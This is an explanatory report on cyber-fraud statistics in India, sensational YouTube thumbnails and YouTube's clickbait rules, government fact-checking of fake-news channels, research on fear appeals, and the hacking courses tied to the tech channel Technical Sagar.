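Complaints can rise because there is more fraud or because more victims report it. Hindustan Times notes that better reporting could account for a significant portion of the cases. The Home Ministry does not track what share of victims come forward, according to NewsMobile's *Centre Highlights Nationwide Crackdown On Cybercrime*, so nobody can separate the two causes. The caller tune promoted the 1930 helpline during the first half of 2025, and complaints rose by 25% that year, as they would if the campaign had persuaded more victims to report fraud.

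The falling average loss since 2024 looks more hopeful. It could mean that awareness has led victims to stop paying sooner, but it could also mean that more people report small frauds or that criminals have changed their methods. Enforcement changed over the same years too. By August 2025 the government had blocked more than 942,000 SIM cards, according to FinTech BizNews' *Rs54.89 Bn Saved In Over 17.82 Lakh Complaints* (2025). With so many possible causes, even a steep fall in fraud would not show how much any one YouTube channel had contributed.

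Police figures are no better a guide, because they cover only a small fraction of complaints. The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* gives 29,758 police cases of cyber fraud in 2024, about one for every 64 complaints on the portal. ThePrint reported that police opened 55,484 formal cybercrime cases in 2025, down from 66,370 in 2024, even as complaints rose. Home Ministry sources told ThePrint that banks and police were blocking money before complaints became formal cases.

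No official series appears to count AI-enabled fraud separately. A minister told parliament in 2025 that the National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles police statistics, keeps no separate data on AI-driven cybercrime. India's computer emergency response team does not classify incidents as AI-powered either, according to NewsMobile's *Govt Lists Measures To Counter AI-Driven Cyberattacks In Rajya Sabha*. Police would probably record the Sadhguru deepfake under the existing category of investment fraud, and a cloned voice under fraudulent calls. The official figures would therefore not show whether warnings about deepfakes and voice cloning had prevented any of these frauds.

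## Sensational thumbnails and framing in Indian tech video

People decide whether to open a video largely from its title and thumbnail, the still image that represents it in a list. Sensational framing means using these, or the narration, to present a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the content supports. A frightening title is not necessarily sensational, because some frauds are frightening. A title can also be plainly false, which is a more serious fault than exaggeration.

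### Telling exaggeration from falsehood

A hypothetical video covers the Mumbai woman whose "nephew" phoned to ask for bail money. It recounts her case accurately, explains voice cloning, and advises viewers to call the relative back, but it doesn't include a recording of the call. The titles below are invented examples.

| Title | What the video supports | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "He sounded exactly like her nephew and wanted ₹1 lakh" | Both details match her account | Vivid and accurate |
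| "AI has your family's voices. You are next" | One attempted fraud, using a method that could work on many people | Sensational |
| "AI nephew steals ₹1 lakh from Mumbai woman" | She checked with her family and paid nothing | False |
| "Hear the cloned call" | There is no recording | False promise |

"You are next" is the hardest to judge because nobody can check the prediction. The 2.4 million cyber fraud complaints in 2025 equal about one for every 600 Indians, and only some involved AI. Even allowing for unreported cases, the risk is far too low to justify telling every viewer to expect such a call.

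Researchers who label clickbait run into the same difficulty. Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, collected YouTube videos from eight countries and had two people judge whether each thumbnail was misleading. Minor exaggeration did not count if the thumbnail represented the video's theme fairly. The judges' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Islam, Jubaer and colleagues (2026), in *YTClickbait21K*, used a broader definition that included exaggerated and emotionally manipulative cues. Three people judged each of their 21,238 videos, and the kappa was lower, at about 0.65.

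Some of that gap probably comes from the samples, since Naveed and colleagues set out to find 200 misleading and 200 honest thumbnails in each country, which favours clear cases. But it is also easier to agree that a promised recording is missing than that a title is too alarming.

A critic cannot judge a video by its title alone. *ThumbnailTruth* (Naveed, Uzmi and Qazi, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, cites a small study in which nine of 87 videos had titles that looked like clickbait, but none of the nine turned out to be misleading when the researchers watched them. Lurid titles from Technical Sagar would therefore be weak evidence against the channel unless someone had also watched the videos.

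### YouTube's rules for India

On 18 December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stricter enforcement against "egregious clickbait", starting in India. It defined this as a title or thumbnail that promises something the video does not deliver, and said the problem was especially serious with breaking news and current events. Its examples included a title announcing the president's resignation on a video that never discusses it, and a thumbnail advertising top political news on a video with no news. YouTube added elections and politics as sensitive topics in a January 2025 entry in its log of policy changes.

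YouTube planned to focus on new uploads and, at first, to remove videos without issuing a "strike", a formal penalty that can eventually lead to a channel's removal. Asianet Newsable pointed out that the company had not explained how it would detect a mismatch or what it would treat as news. A YouTube spokesperson said enforcement would expand to more countries in the following months, according to Fast Company Middle East.

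In May 2026 YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* prohibited "misleading metadata or thumbnails", but by July its *Spam Policy* referred instead to "malicious clickbait". The policy's example was a title offering a full sports match on a video that contains only a clip. "Malicious" may mean that YouTube now looks for an intention to deceive, although both versions depend on whether the video contains what the title promised. A creator who breaks the current rules can lose advertising income or receive a warning or strike, and YouTube can terminate the channel after three strikes within 90 days.

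It is unknown how often YouTube applies the rule in India. YouTube removed 3.44 million videos uploaded from India between April and June 2026, nearly 31% of the world total, according to Prokerala's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). But it gives the reasons for removals only worldwide, and child safety accounted for 68% of that total.

Evidence from other countries suggests that enforcement is slow. Naveed and colleagues found 1,359 videos with misleading thumbnails in their collection, and only 65 videos disappeared over seven weeks. Their study covered eight countries, including Pakistan but not India. Detection technology is probably not the main obstacle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, classified thumbnails correctly 93.8% of the time at best, for about four US cents a video. It did worst on science and technology videos,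 where it was still right about 87.5% of the time.

The invented title "Hear the cloned call" would break YouTube's rule, but "You are next" probably would not, because the video does discuss voice cloning. The rule therefore allows creators to exaggerate a real danger, which is tempting for people who run channels about scams.

### Government action against false thumbnails

The Indian government's complaints are mostly about invented news. The fact-checking unit of its Press Information Bureau (PIB) has named several groups of YouTube channels. Deccan Herald reported on three that used images of television channels and news anchors to make false stories look authentic. The Free Press Journal's *PIB bans 6 more YouTube channels for spreading fake news* describes six others with nearly 2 million subscribers and more than 510 million views. Its headline says the PIB banned the channels, but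 the article says only that the PIB exposed them.

A further nine channels had 8.3 million subscribers between them, according to ThePrint. Some claimed that banks were closing or that the government had banned 200- and 500-rupee notes. The information ministry accused such channels of making money through "clickbait, sensational false thumbnails". In June 2024, PIB's fact check unit objected to 134 videos on 12 channels, according to ThePrint's *PIB's fact check unit busts fake news in 134 videos*. One false claim was that families could get ₹51,000 towards a daughter's wedding.

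These channels made up events and benefits, whereas a sensational fraud warning exaggerates a real danger. The unit would probably not act on such a warning. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the public can send the unit suspicious information about the Government of India, so an exaggerated video about cloned voices would not qualify unless it also made up something like an official order.

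Critics can also blame the wrong person for a thumbnail. Asianet Newsable reported that a channel called "a.sharmaexpress" had falsely announced a police case against Narendra Modi and Amit Shah, and attributed the channel's claims to the journalist Abhisar Sharma. That attribution is doubtful, because *Indian Journalists Sound Alarm Over Their AI Clones On YouTube* (Kumar, 2025) found more than 40 channels using AI voices to impersonate Hindi journalists, including Sharma. YouTube suspended 21 of them after Kumar's publication reported them. Sharma said people were abusing him on his real channel because they believed he ran a fake one.

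None of these reports names Technical Sagar or criticises Hindi tech creators as a group. They cover news and politics, so the omission is not evidence that tech channels avoid sensational framing. The 2023 blog post praises Technical Sagar for revealing "the dark secrets of the internet", which would make a sensational title, but the phrase is the blogger's.

### What an exaggerated warning gains and loses

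Exaggeration may attract clicks but weaken the lesson. Viewers who believe that cloned voices are everywhere may overlook an ordinary fake bank message, or refuse to help a nephew who really has been arrested. Some may decide that nobody can defend themselves against AI and ignore the advice. Others may skip a warning that describes the next call they receive because several earlier "urgent" warnings came to nothing.

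Creators can fairly argue that a sober video protects nobody if nobody opens it, but the value of exaggerating depends on how many extra viewers it brings in. Naveed and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which misleading thumbnails raised click-through rates by 14%. That figure is second-hand and covers misleading thumbnails in general, so it is only a rough guide to fraud warnings.

Taking it at face value, an exaggerated title attracts 114 viewers for every 100 that an accurate one attracts. More people are then protected only if viewers of the exaggerated version are at least about 88% as likely to act on the advice as viewers of the accurate one. A title can also be both accurate and interesting. The one about the caller who sounded exactly like the nephew is accurate, and it might win many of the same clicks.

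There is little direct evidence on lost trust. Naveed and colleagues write that misleading thumbnails undermine trust, but their experiments tested AI models, not viewers. The worry about helplessness is better studied, mainly in research on health and road safety.

### Why a warning needs an action

A "fear appeal" is a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises several defensive reactions to such messages that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn against the person warning them, or forget the message and play down the threat.

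The communication researcher Kim Witte's extended parallel process model is meant to predict when this will happen. In the model, as *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes it, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If neither worries them, the message fails. If they are worried enough, they then judge whether they can carry out the recommended action and whether it will work. People who believe both act against the danger, while the rest try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by telling themselves that they can text safely while driving.

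A viewer who learns only that criminals can copy her son's voice can do little except worry or assume she would recognize a fake. If she also learns from the video to hang up and call his saved number, she has a one-minute check that she can expect to work.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, the largest test of fear appeals, combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. They worked better when they assured people that they could act and that the action would help, but still had some effect without that assurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. These results count against the claim that frightening people usually leaves them helpless.

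According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, Kok and colleagues argue that a threat changes behaviour only in people who are confident they can act, and that studies of frightening pictures on cigarette packets did not take this confidence into account. Several critics called their reading of the evidence one-sided. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

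Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. Threatening road-safety messages strongly increased fear (a correlation of 0.64), but the evidence from earlier studies was mixed on whether such messages changed driving. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

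*When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment on computer security warnings, which are more like thumbnails. A prominent, highly threatening warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than a less prominent, milder one. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The type of warning accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in people's answers. The warnings made no significant difference to how vulnerable people felt.

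This research supports vivid warnings but not exaggeration, because it compares frightening messages with milder ones or with no message, and a frightening message can still be accurate.

Most people who see a thumbnail never open the video, a problem these experiments do not address. If one in twenty does, the other nineteen see the threat without the advice. A creator could reach them by putting the advice in the title, for example "Son in trouble on the phone? Hang up and ring him back". That title is accurate and useful even to people who scroll past, though it gives them less reason to click.

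Official material depends less on clicks. A handbook from I4C covers two dozen topics, including digital arrest and deepfakes, in a dull but practical format of dos and don'ts.

### The hacking courses

Any creator who earns money from advertising has a reason to exaggerate, because more views bring in more money. Technical Sagar's owner may also want to promote the hacking courses mentioned in *Top 5 Tech YouTube Channels in India (2023)*. The blog post advises against the courses because YouTube has plenty of free lessons, but it does not describe a dissatisfied student or a false promise. Abhishek Sagar's own account of the courses has not been found, so their price and content are unknown.

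Selling hacking courses is ordinary business in India. The E&ICT Academy at IIT Kanpur, one of the country's leading engineering institutes, lists one for ₹8,900. IIT Kharagpur, another institute in the same group, offers *Ethical Hacking*, an online course taught by Sengupta with 47,745 people enrolled. It covers networking, cryptography and securing systems against attack, and is meant largely for engineering students. Such a course can be worthwhile for someone who wants to work in security, but people don't need it to check whether a call really came from a nephew, because they can ring him back.

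The courses would be a concern if the channel used fear of fraud to sell them, and its videos could show whether it does. A video on voice cloning that describes the danger and then presents a course as the way to stay safe is selling viewers something they do not need. Mentioning a course separately does no harm if the video gives the full advice for free.
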